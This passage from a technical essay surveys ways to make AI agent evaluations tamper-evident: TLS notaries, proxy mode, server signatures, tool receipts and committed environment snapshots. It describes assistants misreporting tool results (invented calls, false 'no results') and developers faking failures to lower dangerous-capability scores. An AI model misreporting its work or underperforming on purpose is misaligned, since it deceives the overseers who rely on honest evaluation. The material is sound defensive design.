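The developer can't add a witness after the session, because it could have forged its recording of any session it ran alone. Developers' logs of past agent runs therefore can't provide this kind of evidence. Anyone planning a committed evaluation has to arrange the witness before the first tool call.

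### Notaries and their readers

The people who need convincing often can't be online during a run, and there may be thousands of them. TLSNotary's developers noted in early documentation that an auditor both checks that the data is genuine and reads it, but can do the check without reading the data. They proposed a "blind notary server" that would only do the check.

A notary takes the verifier's part in the live session and then signs an attestation that, roughly, it took part in a real TLS session. The attestation includes commitments to the server's identity and to the data exchanged. The developer keeps it and can later reveal as much of the committed information as they choose. A reader checks the notary's signature, the server's certificate, and whether the revealed information matches the commitments. Any number of readers can run these checks at any time, but the checks would not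 detect a notary that had helped the developer invent the session.

*VET Your Agent*, which uses notaries to authenticate an agent's API calls, assumes that the notary is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but may try to read what passes through. That assumption is reasonable when the main worry is privacy, but when someone disputes a score, the notary's honesty is itself in question.

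Readers can reduce the risk by requiring several notaries. Under an M-of-N rule, the reader recognises N notaries and accepts a result if at least M of them have signed it. If three of five must sign, a developer would have to corrupt three notaries to pass off a forgery, and the evaluation could still go ahead with two notaries offline. If each notary had a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance of three or more being corrupt would be about 0.1%. The notaries are unlikely to be independent if the developer selects and pays all five, so the test's author or its readers should choose them.

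This rule is more awkward to apply to agents. Each session has only one verifier, so the harness has to repeat the request for every notary. The freight company should return the same forty numbers each time, but a search engine may return different results, and repeating a request that places an order would place several orders. Splitting one notary's role among several organisations would avoid the repetition, but TLSNotary calls that "not yet practical".

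The notary can also run inside a trusted execution environment, so that its operator can't sign for a session that never happened. In *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK*, Xie (2025) calls this the best practice against collusion. Xie works at Primus Labs, a company that makes TLS attestation software.

TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* describes a related change at Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency. Peer used to be the only notary for its own payments, so one compromised operator could have approved a payment that nobody had made. In 2026 it moved notarization into an Amazon enclave, which also cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one. But the enclave makes the web request itself, so it has access to the user's login token and the full reply. TLSNotary, which acknowledges that it isn't neutral, would prefer to run an ordinary TLS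 attestation verifier inside the enclave, where the verifier would handle only encrypted data.

Privacy matters less in an evaluation, because the secret is usually an API key belonging to the developer, who can cancel it after the test. So an enclave that makes the requests itself might be good enough. Readers would have to trust the hardware vendor and confirm that the enclave runs the published code.

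### Choosing a witness for a confidential test

An auditor that checks the whole evaluation will read most of the trace, so it may as well run the verifier itself. It then doesn't need a notary for its own purposes, and other people can rely on its report as far as they trust the auditor. The auditor's software has to be online for every witnessed tool call, and the developer will often pay the auditor's fee.

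A government institute that tests AI models doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and regulators in the same country would probably accept its word. Readers abroad might not, especially if the government wants the company to succeed. An institute may also have secret tasks, on weapons for example, which would make it reluctant to let an outside notary watch the traffic.

A commercial notary doesn't need to understand the test. It can offer the same service to banks and shops, which should make it cheaper, and five such companies are easier to find than five government institutes. But it would probably be the least able to spot anything strange about an evaluation, so someone else has to read the opened sessions.

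In MPC-TLS, the notary sees when the session took place, the length of the requests and replies, the number of round trips and the cipher, according to TLSNotary. It doesn't learn which server the developer contacted unless the developer reveals it. In proxy mode, the notary opens the connection to the server, so it has to know the domain name.

| What the witness learns | Notary in MPC-TLS | Notary in proxy mode | Auditor who reads the opened session |
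|---|---|---|---|
| Time and message lengths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which server | Not by default | Yes | Yes |
| Text of request and reply | No | No | Whatever the developer reveals |

The list of domains an agent contacts can reveal much of a confidential test. A notary that sees the agent contact a parts supplier and then a freight company can roughly guess the task. If the list leaked, other developers could train their models on those sites before taking the test.

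The notary sees a hash of all the handshake messages, including the server's certificate, so it could try to identify the server by collecting every certificate on the web and testing each one against the hash. But the hash also covers the server's signature, which the notary doesn't see and can't predict. TLSNotary's *Server Identity Privacy* argues that the signature contains enough randomness to prevent this.

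A verifier may also want assurance that the server is an approved one without learning which one it was. *DiStefano* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the client prove in zero knowledge that the handshake carries a valid signature from one of N approved servers. *Ticket to Hide* (Little, Roche and Varia, 2026) describes a faster protocol that hides the server among 100 and takes less than three seconds over a long-distance network, about 3.5 times as long as a normal TLS interaction. Both protocols are for TLS 1.3. With either, a developer could publish the full list of permitted sites in advance and keep secret which task used which site.

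### Proxy mode step by step

Proxy mode doesn't split the session keys. The verifier relays the traffic, and the developer holds the complete keys throughout. The developer still can't change the server's reply, because the verifier has already recorded the encrypted version on its way through. The idea goes back to DECO, according to a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). TLSNotary announced its own version in April 2026. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* and the announcement describe the steps:

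1. Before connecting, the developer and verifier prepare the zero-knowledge circuits that they will use at the end.
2. The harness carries out a normal TLS handshake through the verifier, sends its request and receives the reply. The verifier forwards and records every encrypted packet. The harness keeps the master secret, from which TLS 1.2 derives all the session's keys.
3. After the session, the developer proves that it knows a master secret which, combined with the public values in the recorded handshake, produces a set of session keys and two check values. The master secret and the keys stay hidden.
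4. The verifier compares these check values with the Finished messages in its recording.
5. The developer proves the value of h, the secret point that GCM uses to compute tags on the server's records. The verifier then recomputes the tag on every record of the reply and compares it with the one it saw.
6. The developer reveals or hides parts of the session, as in MPC-TLS.

Each side ends the handshake by sending an encrypted Finished message, which contains a check value computed from the master secret and all the handshake messages so far. Only a party that completed this handshake could know a master secret that gives the right values, so a match ties the developer's hidden secret to the session that the verifier relayed. The tags then tie the reply to the same keys.

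Without steps 3 to 5, the developer might decrypt the genuine recording with a false key, exploiting the GCM weakness that DECO's key commitment guards against.

### When relaying alone is enough

In *Proxying Is Enough* (2025), Luo, Jia and colleagues asked whether the verifier could skip the proof about keys if the developer revealed the whole reply. In their protocol, the verifier only relays and records the traffic. At the end, the developer hands over the reply and the key for the server's messages, and the verifier checks that its recording decrypts to that reply.

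They found that this isn't secure for every kind of data sent over TLS. The client learns the real key k as soon as the handshake ends, before the server has replied. It can then construct a ciphertext that decrypts to a text m under k and to a different text m′ under another key k′. Next it gets the server to send m, which a bank customer might do by moving money until the balance reads 10. The verifier records the genuine encrypted reply. The customer then gives the verifier k′, under which the same recording shows a balance of 1,000.

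Web traffic happens to prevent this. In the first 54 bytes of a typical HTTP reply, only the status code and the date and time can vary. There are 63 status codes and, if the verifier allows an hour's leeway, 3,600 possible times, so only 226,800 of the 2^432 strings of that length are possible openings. A forger needs both m and m′ to start with one of them.

Luo and colleagues prove that an attacker who evaluates the cipher q times succeeds with probability at most about q²/2^221. Their calculation uses 56 bytes instead of 54, and with 54 the formula gives about q²/2^205. With that bound, an attacker who made 2^64 evaluations would have at most roughly a one in 2^77 chance of success.

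The proof relies on servers putting the date near the top of the reply. This is good practice according to the HTTP standard, and Apache and Nginx, two popular web server programs, do it. Anyone preparing an evaluation can check beforehand whether the sites on its list do too.

Luo and colleagues estimate that plain relaying saves 60–90% of the running time. They based this on timings published for other protocols and didn't time an implementation of their own. Plain relaying also works with TLS 1.3, because the verifier only forwards messages, whereas TLSNotary's proxy mode proves the key derivation of TLS 1.2. After revealing the key, the developer needs a new connection or fresh keys for the next request.

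### Who controls the route to the server?

Both modes assume that the server is honest and that the developer and verifier don't collude. Proxy mode also assumes that the verifier's connection reaches the real server and that nobody tampers with it. An attacker might divert the connection by falsifying data in DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses, or in BGP, which networks use to exchange routing information.

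TLS normally protects against this, because an impostor can't produce the real server's signature. But a dishonest developer in proxy mode already has the session keys. Luo and colleagues describe how the developer could let the real server complete the handshake, then take over the connection and send its own records encrypted under those keys. The certificate, signature and tags would all be valid. The attack works even if the verifier saved a copy of the server's certificate in advance. In MPC-TLS, taking over the connection this way wouldn't help the developer, because it doesn't have the complete key until it has committed to the reply.

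Most companies can't take over a connection halfway through, but some AI developers are well placed to do it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train models and also rent out the kind of servers a verifier might run on. A verifier testing one of their models should use a different company's network. It could also repeat a sample of the requests from a second location and compare the replies.

Both TLSNotary and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* recommend MPC-TLS for high-stakes uses. That seems right for a test that decides whether a company may release a model. For an ordinary capability benchmark, a developer would probably find it easier to influence a notary than to hijack a network route, and MPC-TLS protects no better against a corrupt notary than the faster method does.

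Proxy mode makes it harder for a developer to fake a timeout, which a developer might do in tests for dangerous capabilities to make the agent fail. In MPC-TLS, the developer controls the connection and can drop the server's reply. In proxy mode, the verifier forwards the request and sees whether the server replies. The developer could still send a faulty request on purpose, so the verifier should ask to see the request whenever a call fails.

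### How long each method takes

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks*, from May 2026, compares the two modes on simulated networks, with a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte reply. Each reported time is the average of ten runs on a 16-core desktop processor.

| Connection | Bandwidth | Latency | MPC-TLS | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 20 Mbps | 20 ms | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 30 Mbps | 30 ms | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
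| Fibre | 100 Mbps | 15 ms | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Most of the difference in speed comes from about 30 megabytes of data that the developer has to upload in MPC-TLS before the handshake begins. The upload takes around 52 seconds at 5 Mbps but about one second at 1 Gbps. Proxy mode doesn't need this data. In TLSNotary's tests, it was 12.5 times as fast as MPC-TLS on the slowest connection and 1.8 times as fast on the gigabit one.

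The gigabit result is more relevant to agents, since a developer's harness usually runs in a data centre with a fast connection. Distance to the verifier still matters there, because MPC-TLS needs about forty rounds of messages during the handshake. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, it took 13.3 seconds, against 6.2 for proxy mode. Xie likewise advises placing verifiers close to their users.

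Reply size affects both modes about equally. If the developer hides even one byte, it has to prove in zero knowledge that the rest of the reply decrypts correctly. At 100 Mbps, this added about 1.2 seconds for a 50-kilobyte reply in MPC-TLS and 1.5 seconds in proxy mode.

A developer that reveals the whole reply can avoid this overhead by giving the verifier the key for the server's messages. According to TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), a false key wouldn't work because the developer still has to prove that the key comes from the recorded handshake. In TLSNotary's tests on a cable connection, fully revealed replies of 1 and 51 kilobytes both took about 14.5 seconds in MPC-TLS and 1.6 seconds in proxy mode. With one byte hidden, the larger reply took 17.4 seconds in MPC-TLS and 4.6 seconds in proxy mode. The method is particularly suited to public pages, which usually contain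 nothing to hide.

These timings come from development builds. TLSNotary reported further performance improvements when it released Beta 1 in November, so its current software should be somewhat faster.

Other groups' figures are hard to compare with these. For TLS 1.3, Celi and colleagues report that the online part of DiStefano takes less than a second and uses at most 80 kilobytes of traffic, but this excludes the preparation, which accounts for most of the data in TLSNotary's MPC mode. Primus has published an open benchmark, zktls-bench, which runs several open-source tools on different devices and networks. Xie reports that in this benchmark, proxy mode built on QuickSilver is "up to 30x and 145x faster than alternatives". For MPC-TLS, he reports that the garble-then-prove scheme is up to ten times as fast as other methods. He helped design that scheme, so the comparison isn't independent,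 though anyone can rerun the code.

Primus has also used its software on real websites, producing 360,000 successful attestations by early 2025. Its browser extension could prove the origin of a 200-kilobyte image from ChatGPT in under two minutes. That is slow for one observation, but these proofs run more slowly in a browser. In TLSNotary's tests, proxy mode took 7.3 seconds for a 51-kilobyte reply in a browser and 2.6 seconds in an ordinary program.

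### Long pages, busy pages and blocked addresses

In MPC-TLS, the two parties must agree before connecting on how many bytes the session may send and receive, and the session aborts if it exceeds either limit. An agent can't know in advance how long a page will be, but TLSNotary's *Configuration* explains that a high limit on received data adds almost no overhead. The harness stores the encrypted reply and decrypts it alone after the connection closes, so evaluators can set the limit well above the longest page they expect.

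MPC-TLS is a bad choice for tasks that involve uploading files. At the rate TLSNotary projected, submitting a 100-kilobyte spreadsheet would require uploading about a gigabyte to the verifier. Proxy mode has no comparable overhead.

Modern web pages also rarely arrive in one reply. A browser downloads the page, then scripts and data, often from several domains, and assembles the text the agent reads. A witness would have to cover all of these requests, and the verifier would have to repeat the assembly to confirm the final text. Test designers can avoid most of this work by giving the agent a tool that fetches one document at a time, or by choosing sites with an API.

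A single tool call may need several requests in sequence, for instance to follow a redirect or copy a one-time token from a form. If these requests shared one MPC-TLS session, the two parties would have to decrypt part of each reply jointly, and the server may time out during a large reply. Opening a new session for each request is simpler where the site allows it.

Many websites block requests from data-centre addresses to keep out bots. This affects proxy mode because the server sees the verifier's address. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* recommends MPC-TLS for these sites because the request then comes from the user's own home or mobile connection. The advice is less useful for evaluations, since the harness is usually in a data centre too. The verifier could route its traffic through a home connection, but whoever runs that connection becomes another party who might tamper with the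 traffic.

Even a server that accepts data-centre traffic may reply differently depending on where a request comes from. A shop might show the verifier prices in another currency. Some paid APIs accept a customer's key only from addresses the customer has registered. If the freight company does this, the developer has to register the verifier's address or use MPC-TLS.

The supplier's price list needs neither method because the page is public. The verifier can open it, sign a copy and pass the text to the harness, provided that the site serves the verifier the same page it serves the client. As Luo and colleagues point out, a verifier could always fetch data itself, and the usual objection is that it would need the client's password, which a public page doesn't require.

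## Could websites and tools simply sign their answers?

A source that signs its replies removes the need for a live witness. It signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. An ordinary TLS tag doesn't provide this protection, because anyone who can check it can also forge it. If the freight company signed the agent's request, the forty numbers and the time as one message, the developer could save that message and a regulator could check it a year later without trusting the developer or a notary.

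The signature has to cover the request as well as the reply. *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a service that returns share prices. A signed reply of "$10" is useless unless it also shows which share the customer asked about. Similarly, a signature on the forty numbers alone wouldn't show whether they were the charges for 2026 or 2019.

### Three signing schemes for websites

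TLS-N is an extension to TLS 1.3 in which the server signs a summary of the whole session:

1. During the handshake, the client asks for TLS-N. The server can decline. If it accepts, it notes the time.
2. The server hashes each record that either side sends, together with the record's length and sender. It folds each hash h_i into a running value, c_i = H(c_(i−1), h_i), so it doesn't have to store the records.
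3. When the client asks for evidence, the server signs the final value, the start time and the current time with the private key that belongs to its certificate.
4. The client combines the signature with its own saved records and the certificate to make a proof.

Changing, dropping or reordering a record would change the final value, so the signature would no longer match. The two times let a reader reject any session that lasted too long, which stops a client from holding a session open for hours and presenting an old price as current.

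The client can also hide secrets if it asks to in the handshake. The server then splits each record into small pieces (16 bytes in the prototype) and hashes each piece with its own random number, so the client can reveal some pieces and give only the hashes of others. Readers still see how much text is missing, so someone who knows the length of the freight company's keys could spot a second "year" parameter hidden behind the key.

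In tests by Ritzdorf and colleagues, TLS-N added less than 1.5 milliseconds to a request with a reply of up to 10 kilobytes, far less than TLS attestation adds. But they had to modify Mozilla's TLS library and a module for the Apache web server, and any other site would need modified software too. An older IETF draft for adding such signatures to TLS has expired.

Signed HTTP Exchanges spread much further, mainly because they made pages load faster. Hempenius and Mullins explain in *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)* that a site signs a file containing a page's address and the server's response. Any other server can then deliver the file, and the browser still shows the original site's address. Google Search used this to load a likely result before the user clicked on it.

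An evaluation could use the same files as evidence for a public page such as the supplier's price list. However, a signed exchange can stay valid for up to seven days. If the supplier changed its prices during that time, a dishonest developer could choose whichever signed version suited the agent. The verifier could insist on a shorter limit, because the file includes the signing date.

Support for signed exchanges is shrinking. Cloudflare (2026), which delivers web pages for many sites, switched them off in October 2025 and declared the feature end-of-life in June 2026. Google Search stopped relying on them for AMP pages, a fast-loading format for phones, in July 2026, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*. *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*, a browser compatibility table from Can I use, shows support in Chrome, Edge and Opera but not in Firefox or Safari. Site owners can still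 make signed exchanges with open-source tools, but they have less reason to.

The newest scheme is a general IETF standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), which specifies how to sign chosen components of a web request or reply. The signature on a reply can also cover parts of the request that prompted it. The freight company could accept its customers' keys on a separate, unsigned header line, so that the developer could publish everything the signature covers.

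This flexibility means a verifier has to check which components a site signed. The standard also allows message authentication codes in place of signatures, but those wouldn't convince an outsider. The standard doesn't require sites to sign their replies, so a test designer would have to ask each source to do so.

### Sources have to cooperate

Zhang and colleagues designed DECO, which doesn't need the server owner's permission, partly because they doubted that sources would cooperate. A signing scheme requires changes to every server and lets the server's owner decide which data customers can prove to others. A bank that didn't want its customers to take their records elsewhere could refuse to sign them.

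This objection is weaker for evaluations, because the test designer often chooses the tools. A designer who runs the tool servers can sign their replies, which adds no new party to trust because everyone already relies on the designer for the tasks and correct answers. For a commercial service, the designer can include signing in the contract. The freight company already has an agreement with each customer who holds a key, and it might sign replies for a fee.

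The objection still applies to agents that search the open web, where one run can visit dozens of sites that nobody chose in advance. A designer could restrict the agent to sources that sign their answers, but the test would then measure something narrower than the ability to find information online.

Signing can also work when the data must stay secret. Gopalakrishna describes a source that returns a value along with a signature tying the value to a commitment. The freight company could send the forty numbers this way, and the evaluation's proof could use the signed commitment instead of the hash that TLSNotary's software provides.

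### Receipts for tool calls

A tool receipt is a signed record of one tool call and its result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes NabaOS, a system that uses receipts to catch personal assistants misreporting what their tools returned. The software that runs the assistant carries out each call and writes a receipt containing:

- an identifier and the name of the tool
- SHA-256 hashes of the input and the output
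- the number of results, and facts taken from the output, such as senders' names or prices
- the time of the call and how long it took
- a tag computed with HMAC (the keyed hash that some TLS ciphers use) over the identifier, tool name, both hashes and the time

The software keeps the HMAC key. The model sees the output and the receipt's identifier. It has to label each claim in its answer as, for example, a direct result, an inference or a report that nothing was found, and cite the receipt that supports the claim. A checking program compares the answer with the receipts. An invented call has no matching receipt, and a call left out of the answer has a receipt that no claim cites.

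The paper states that changing the number of results would invalidate the tag, but the listed formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts. Someone who can edit stored receipts could change either one without invalidating the tag. A checker should recompute both from the saved output, whose hash the tag covers.

The experiment used 1,800 synthetic exchanges in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. In 600 of them the assistant's answer was correct. The other 1,200 each contained one of six kinds of inserted error, with 200 examples of each kind.

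| Inserted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The answer cites a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | "No results found" when there were some | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | A different sender or share price | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Five emails instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | "Alice is worried about the deadline" | 82.3% |
| Invented source | A web address that the assistant never opened | 78.4% |

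The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six groups are the same size and their rates average 87%. NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a small classifier that used only features of the response, caught 68% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers. The experiment didn't test omitted calls. NabaOS missed about one invented call in seventeen, which is odd because finding a missing receipt takes only a lookup.

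The paper argues that receipts suit assistants better than zero-knowledge proofs of the model's computation, which can take minutes per query and need specialised graphics hardware. The delay and the hardware requirement matter less in an evaluation. The paper also accepts that the two methods could work together: proofs would cover the model and receipts would cover its tools.

### Who holds the signing key?

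NabaOS protects a user from an unreliable model. In an evaluation, however, the developer may lie, and it also runs the software that holds the key. The developer could replace the supplier's price list with an invented page, hash that page and issue a receipt that passes every check. NabaOS's HMAC tags, like TLS tags, also can't serve as proof to an outsider. Public-key signatures would fix that, but the developer would still do the signing.

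Other receipt systems make the same assumption. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim in an agent's answer to an exact passage in a source and to the record of the run that produced it. When Hu and colleagues swapped claims, passages and records between runs, their checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. Keeping citations and run records separately caught only 18% of swapped claims. These checks would help an auditor spot evidence moved from one run to another, but Hu and colleagues assume that the program recording the run is honest. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a local service signs the receipts, and in an evaluation that service would normally be on the developer's machine.

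Some newer systems move the signing key out of the agent's reach. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that gives tools a common interface. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between the agent's host program and each tool server and signs what passes through. The proxy runs as a separate process and uses public-key signatures, so outsiders can check its receipts. It can also translate the receipts into AER-1, a draft common format that Pipelock, a firewall for agents, also uses.

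Maxwell's proxy distinguishes successful calls, errors reported by the tool, requests that the server rejected before running them, and crashes partway through. It classified all 40 calls correctly in a test with ten of each kind. Such records would be useful in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a developer may want to fake failures, but only if someone other than the developer ran the proxy, because whoever controls the machine can access the key. An agent with direct access to a command line could also bypass the proxy. The current version works only with tool servers on the same machine, unless the user adds a bridge to remote ones.

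*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs the request instead of the reply. For each call, the system writes a manifest listing the tool, its permissions and the time, then checks the manifest against a policy before signing it and letting the tool run. It rejected over 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and forbidden requests. The signed manifests could show that an agent used only the permitted tools, but they give no evidence about what those tools returned. The threat model also excludes dishonest insiders.

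The table below assumes that the model itself can't reach the signing key.

| Who signs | What the developer can forge | What others can forge |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's server | Nothing, unless it runs the tool | The tool's operator can forge its own replies |
| A third-party gateway | Nothing, if the gateway connects directly to an independent tool | The gateway's operator can forge any reply, and the tool's operator its own |
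| The developer's harness | Any reply | The tool's operator can forge its own replies |

An auditor's gateway, which makes the request itself and signs the reply, is probably the best substitute for a source that won't sign. Because it reads the reply directly, it doesn't need the joint computation or proofs of TLS attestation, but it sees the whole exchange, including any API key it has to use. It must also connect to the real tool, because if the "freight company" were a program on the developer's machine, even an honest gateway would sign its invented charges. Maxwell acknowledges the same limit for the proxy, which will sign a false reply from a dishonest tool server.

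### A valid proof about an invented value

A valid proof about a committed number doesn't show where the number came from. Gopalakrishna calls this the "source-integrity gap" and proposes having a program inside a trusted execution environment read the number and commit to it. The chip's signed statement includes a hash of the commitment and the details of the request. The proof includes a hash of the chip's statement, so nobody can pair either one with a substitute.

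The chip's statement identifies the program but not the data it received. An enclave often reaches the network through its host machine, which could feed it false data. To prevent this, the program must open its own TLS connection to the source from inside the enclave, so the host relays only encrypted traffic. The certificates the program trusts must also be part of the code that the chip measures, or the host could redirect the connection to a fake source.

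Gopalakrishna has specified the TLS connection but not built it. The rest of the design ran against a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone could derive, so the tests show that the software works but not that it would stop an attacker. Wider use would also require changes to agent protocols, because neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, has a field for such proofs. Gopalakrishna proposes one that works with both.

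In the import task, the supplier and the freight company could sign their replies. But the third tool call runs a script in the developer's own sandbox, so there is no independent source to sign the result.

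## Can the environment be frozen and committed before the test?

A test designer can avoid most attestation work by keeping the agent off the live web. Before the test, the designer copies the pages, databases and files that the agent may need and publishes a commitment to this copy, called an environment snapshot. The harness then answers every tool call from the snapshot. A verifier only has to check that each observation is in the snapshot, not that a server sent it, so the check needs no witness or live session.

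### One hash for a million pages

Suppose the import task comes with a snapshot of a million web pages, including the supplier's price list. The designer builds a Merkle tree and publishes its root. Each leaf is a hash of one page's address, its text and a random number. A tree with 20 levels has room for 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves, so the path from any page to the root consists of 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes with SHA-256.

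When the agent opens the price list, the evaluation's proof has to establish three things:

- the address in the leaf is the one in the tool call a_1
- the text in the leaf is the observation o_1
- combining the leaf with the 20 hashes on its path, in order, gives the published root

If a developer adds the finished table to the bottom of the page, the page's leaf changes, and the developer can't feasibly find a path from the new leaf to the root.

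Paths stay short even for very large snapshots. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses part of ClueWeb22-B, a collection of about 200 million pages saved in 2022. A path for one page in the whole collection would contain 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. Hashing the page takes more work than checking its path. SHA-256 needs about 780 steps for a 50-kilobyte page and about 40 for a path of 20 hashes. A designer who expects to prove the run in zero knowledge can use a hash function that takes less computation inside proofs, such as Poseidon.

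If the snapshot is public, a verifier with a copy can look up the page. Paths are useful when the snapshot is secret or too large to download, or when the check runs inside a zero-knowledge proof.

The freight company's charges can go into the snapshot too, so the agent needs no secret key. The designer could record the reply to each expected request, but an agent that words its request differently would get nothing. A copy of the underlying table, with a small program that answers requests from it, is more flexible, but the commitment then has to cover the program too.

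### Proving that a page is missing

Agents often guess addresses that don't exist, and a developer that wants a low score could return "page not found" for a page that does exist. The harness therefore needs a way to prove that a page doesn't exist.

One method is to sort the leaves by address before building the tree. Suppose the agent asks for `/prices-2026`, and the snapshot contains `/prices-2025` and `/returns` with nothing between them. The harness reveals these two leaves and their paths, 1,280 bytes in all. Each step in a path goes either left or right, so the path also fixes the leaf's position. The verifier can therefore check that the two leaves are adjacent and that the requested address would fall between them.

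A sorted Merkle tree can reliably prove that a page is absent only if all its leaves are in order. A dishonest builder could put a page in the wrong place and later give a false proof that it is absent. To rule this out, the builder can publish the snapshot or prove once that all the leaves are sorted. A sparse Merkle tree avoids the problem because each address's hash determines its slot. Most of the 2^256 slots are empty, and showing that an address's slot is empty proves that the page is absent. A proof path is nominally 256 hashes long, but usually all except about 20 are hashes of empty branches, which the verifier can compute itself.

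When the environment is frozen and committed in advance, the response to a page request is either the page or a report that it is absent, and both can be proved. A verifier can therefore reject any run that contains a timeout, which would be unfair with live sources.

### Search results need their own proof

Membership proofs don't make search results trustworthy, because a developer can choose which genuine pages the agent sees. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of documents matters in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark with 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, a standard keyword search method, and 93.5% when it was given all the documents that people had marked as relevant evidence. A developer could produce much of that gain by putting the right documents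 at the top of every search, without altering a page.

The verifier therefore has to know that the ranking follows from the committed documents. If the collection is public, the verifier can rerun the search and compare the results. For a secret collection, *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that the ranking is correct without revealing the index.

V3DB covers a common kind of search in which an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The index groups the vectors into lists, each with a central point. A search goes through five steps:

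1. Measure the distance from the query's vector to every central point.
2. Choose the nearest lists.
3. Build a table of distances for the compressed codes that stand in for the stored vectors.
4. Use the table to estimate the distance to every entry in the chosen lists.
5. Return the k nearest entries.

The operator commits to the central points and the lists with a Merkle root, and to the table of codes with a separate hash. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that running these five steps on the committed index produces the returned entries.

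Sorting is expensive inside such a proof, so the prover does it outside and supplies the sorted list. The proof has to check that the sorted entries y_1, …, y_L are the original entries x_1, …, x_L in another order. It does this with a random number α and the equation

(α − x_1)(α − x_2)…(α − x_L) = (α − y_1)(α − y_2)…(α − y_L).

If the two lists differ, this equation holds only with negligible probability. The proof then checks that the first k entries are in order and that none of the others is nearer than the kth.

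In the largest direct comparison, on an index with room for 65,536 vectors, this design cut proving time from 527 seconds to 24 on a 256-core server, using 447 gibibytes of memory. Checking the proof took 11 milliseconds. In a configuration that required less computation, Qiu and colleagues proved a search of a million vectors, each with only 128 numbers, in 6.7 seconds. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question in BrowseComp-Plus, so at that speed the proofs would take about two and a half minutes per question. Longer vectors take more time.

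V3DB takes the query's vector as given. An evaluation would also have to prove that the embedding model produced this vector from the agent's words, because otherwise the developer could secretly search for something else. V3DB also rounds all numbers in a fixed way, whereas ordinary search software can rank near-ties differently on different hardware, which could make an honest result look wrong when a verifier reruns the search.

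### When the agent changes the environment

Many agents book, buy, edit and delete as well as read, and each of these actions affects what they should see next. The designer can handle this by committing to the environment's state and updating the commitment's root with each action.

Suppose a version of the import task also asks the agent to book space for ten pallets on a ship. The freight company's database has four sailings, whose rows have the hashes h_1 to h_4. The starting root is

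R_0 = H(H(h_1, h_2), H(h_3, h_4)).

Sailing 3 has room for 40 pallets, and the agent books ten of them. The developer then shows that the database changed correctly:

1. It reveals the old row, "sailing 3, 40 free", together with h_4 and H(h_1, h_2). The verifier hashes them and gets R_0, so the old row was genuine.
2. The verifier applies the booking rule, 40 − 10 = 30, and hashes the new row to get h_3′.
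3. It computes the new root with the same two neighbouring hashes: R_1 = H(H(h_1, h_2), H(h_3′, h_4)).

No other row can have changed, because the other hashes are the same in both calculations. Each update to a database with a million rows would need 20 neighbouring hashes and about 40 hash computations. If the agent looks up sailing 3 again, the harness has to prove the row against R_1, so a developer that returned the old row, with 40 places free, would fail the check.

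The scoring rule can also use the final root. Benchmarks such as τ-bench and AppWorld grade the state of a database at the end of a task, because an agent can often reach the right result by several routes. A scorer can read the relevant rows of the state that the final root commits to and ignore the rest.

The booking rule here is a single subtraction, but real tools run thousands of lines of code, and someone has to prove that the code ran correctly or rerun it. Rerunning works only if the designer also fixes the clock, any random numbers and the order of simultaneous events. Otherwise, an honest rerun could produce a different root.

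### What designers already freeze

Few of the benchmarks below publish Merkle roots, but many already have the parts that a root would cover.

A container image packages a program with its files and the software it needs. Each image has a digest, the SHA-256 hash of a list that contains the hashes of its parts. Images usually have a tag too, such as "latest", but the owner can move a tag to another image at any time. A commitment to a sandbox therefore has to use the digest.

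Archivists save web pages in WARC files, which record the requests and replies exchanged with a site. According to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*, the newer WACZ format, announced in 2021, packs WARC files and their indexes into a single ZIP file. A browser can fetch one page from that file without downloading the rest.

An archive can replay only what it recorded, so tasks that involve filling in forms or editing content usually need a working site. WebArena provides four self-hosted web applications, with 812 tasks and programs that check the results. For research tasks, a search tool over a fixed collection is often enough. One group of agents tested in *DRBench Pro* (2026) can search one snapshot and open pages from it, with the model provider's own web search switched off. That search runs on the provider's servers and would let in live pages. Search tools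 over fixed collections can handle heavy use, and *DeepResearchGym* (2025) reports about 12 million queries in its first months.

APIs are harder to copy because nobody can list every possible request in advance. StableToolBench, a benchmark of API use, reuses recorded replies and has a language model simulate the API when no recording exists. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) simulate the whole environment to avoid building a real backend, which took about 100,000 lines of code for AppWorld.

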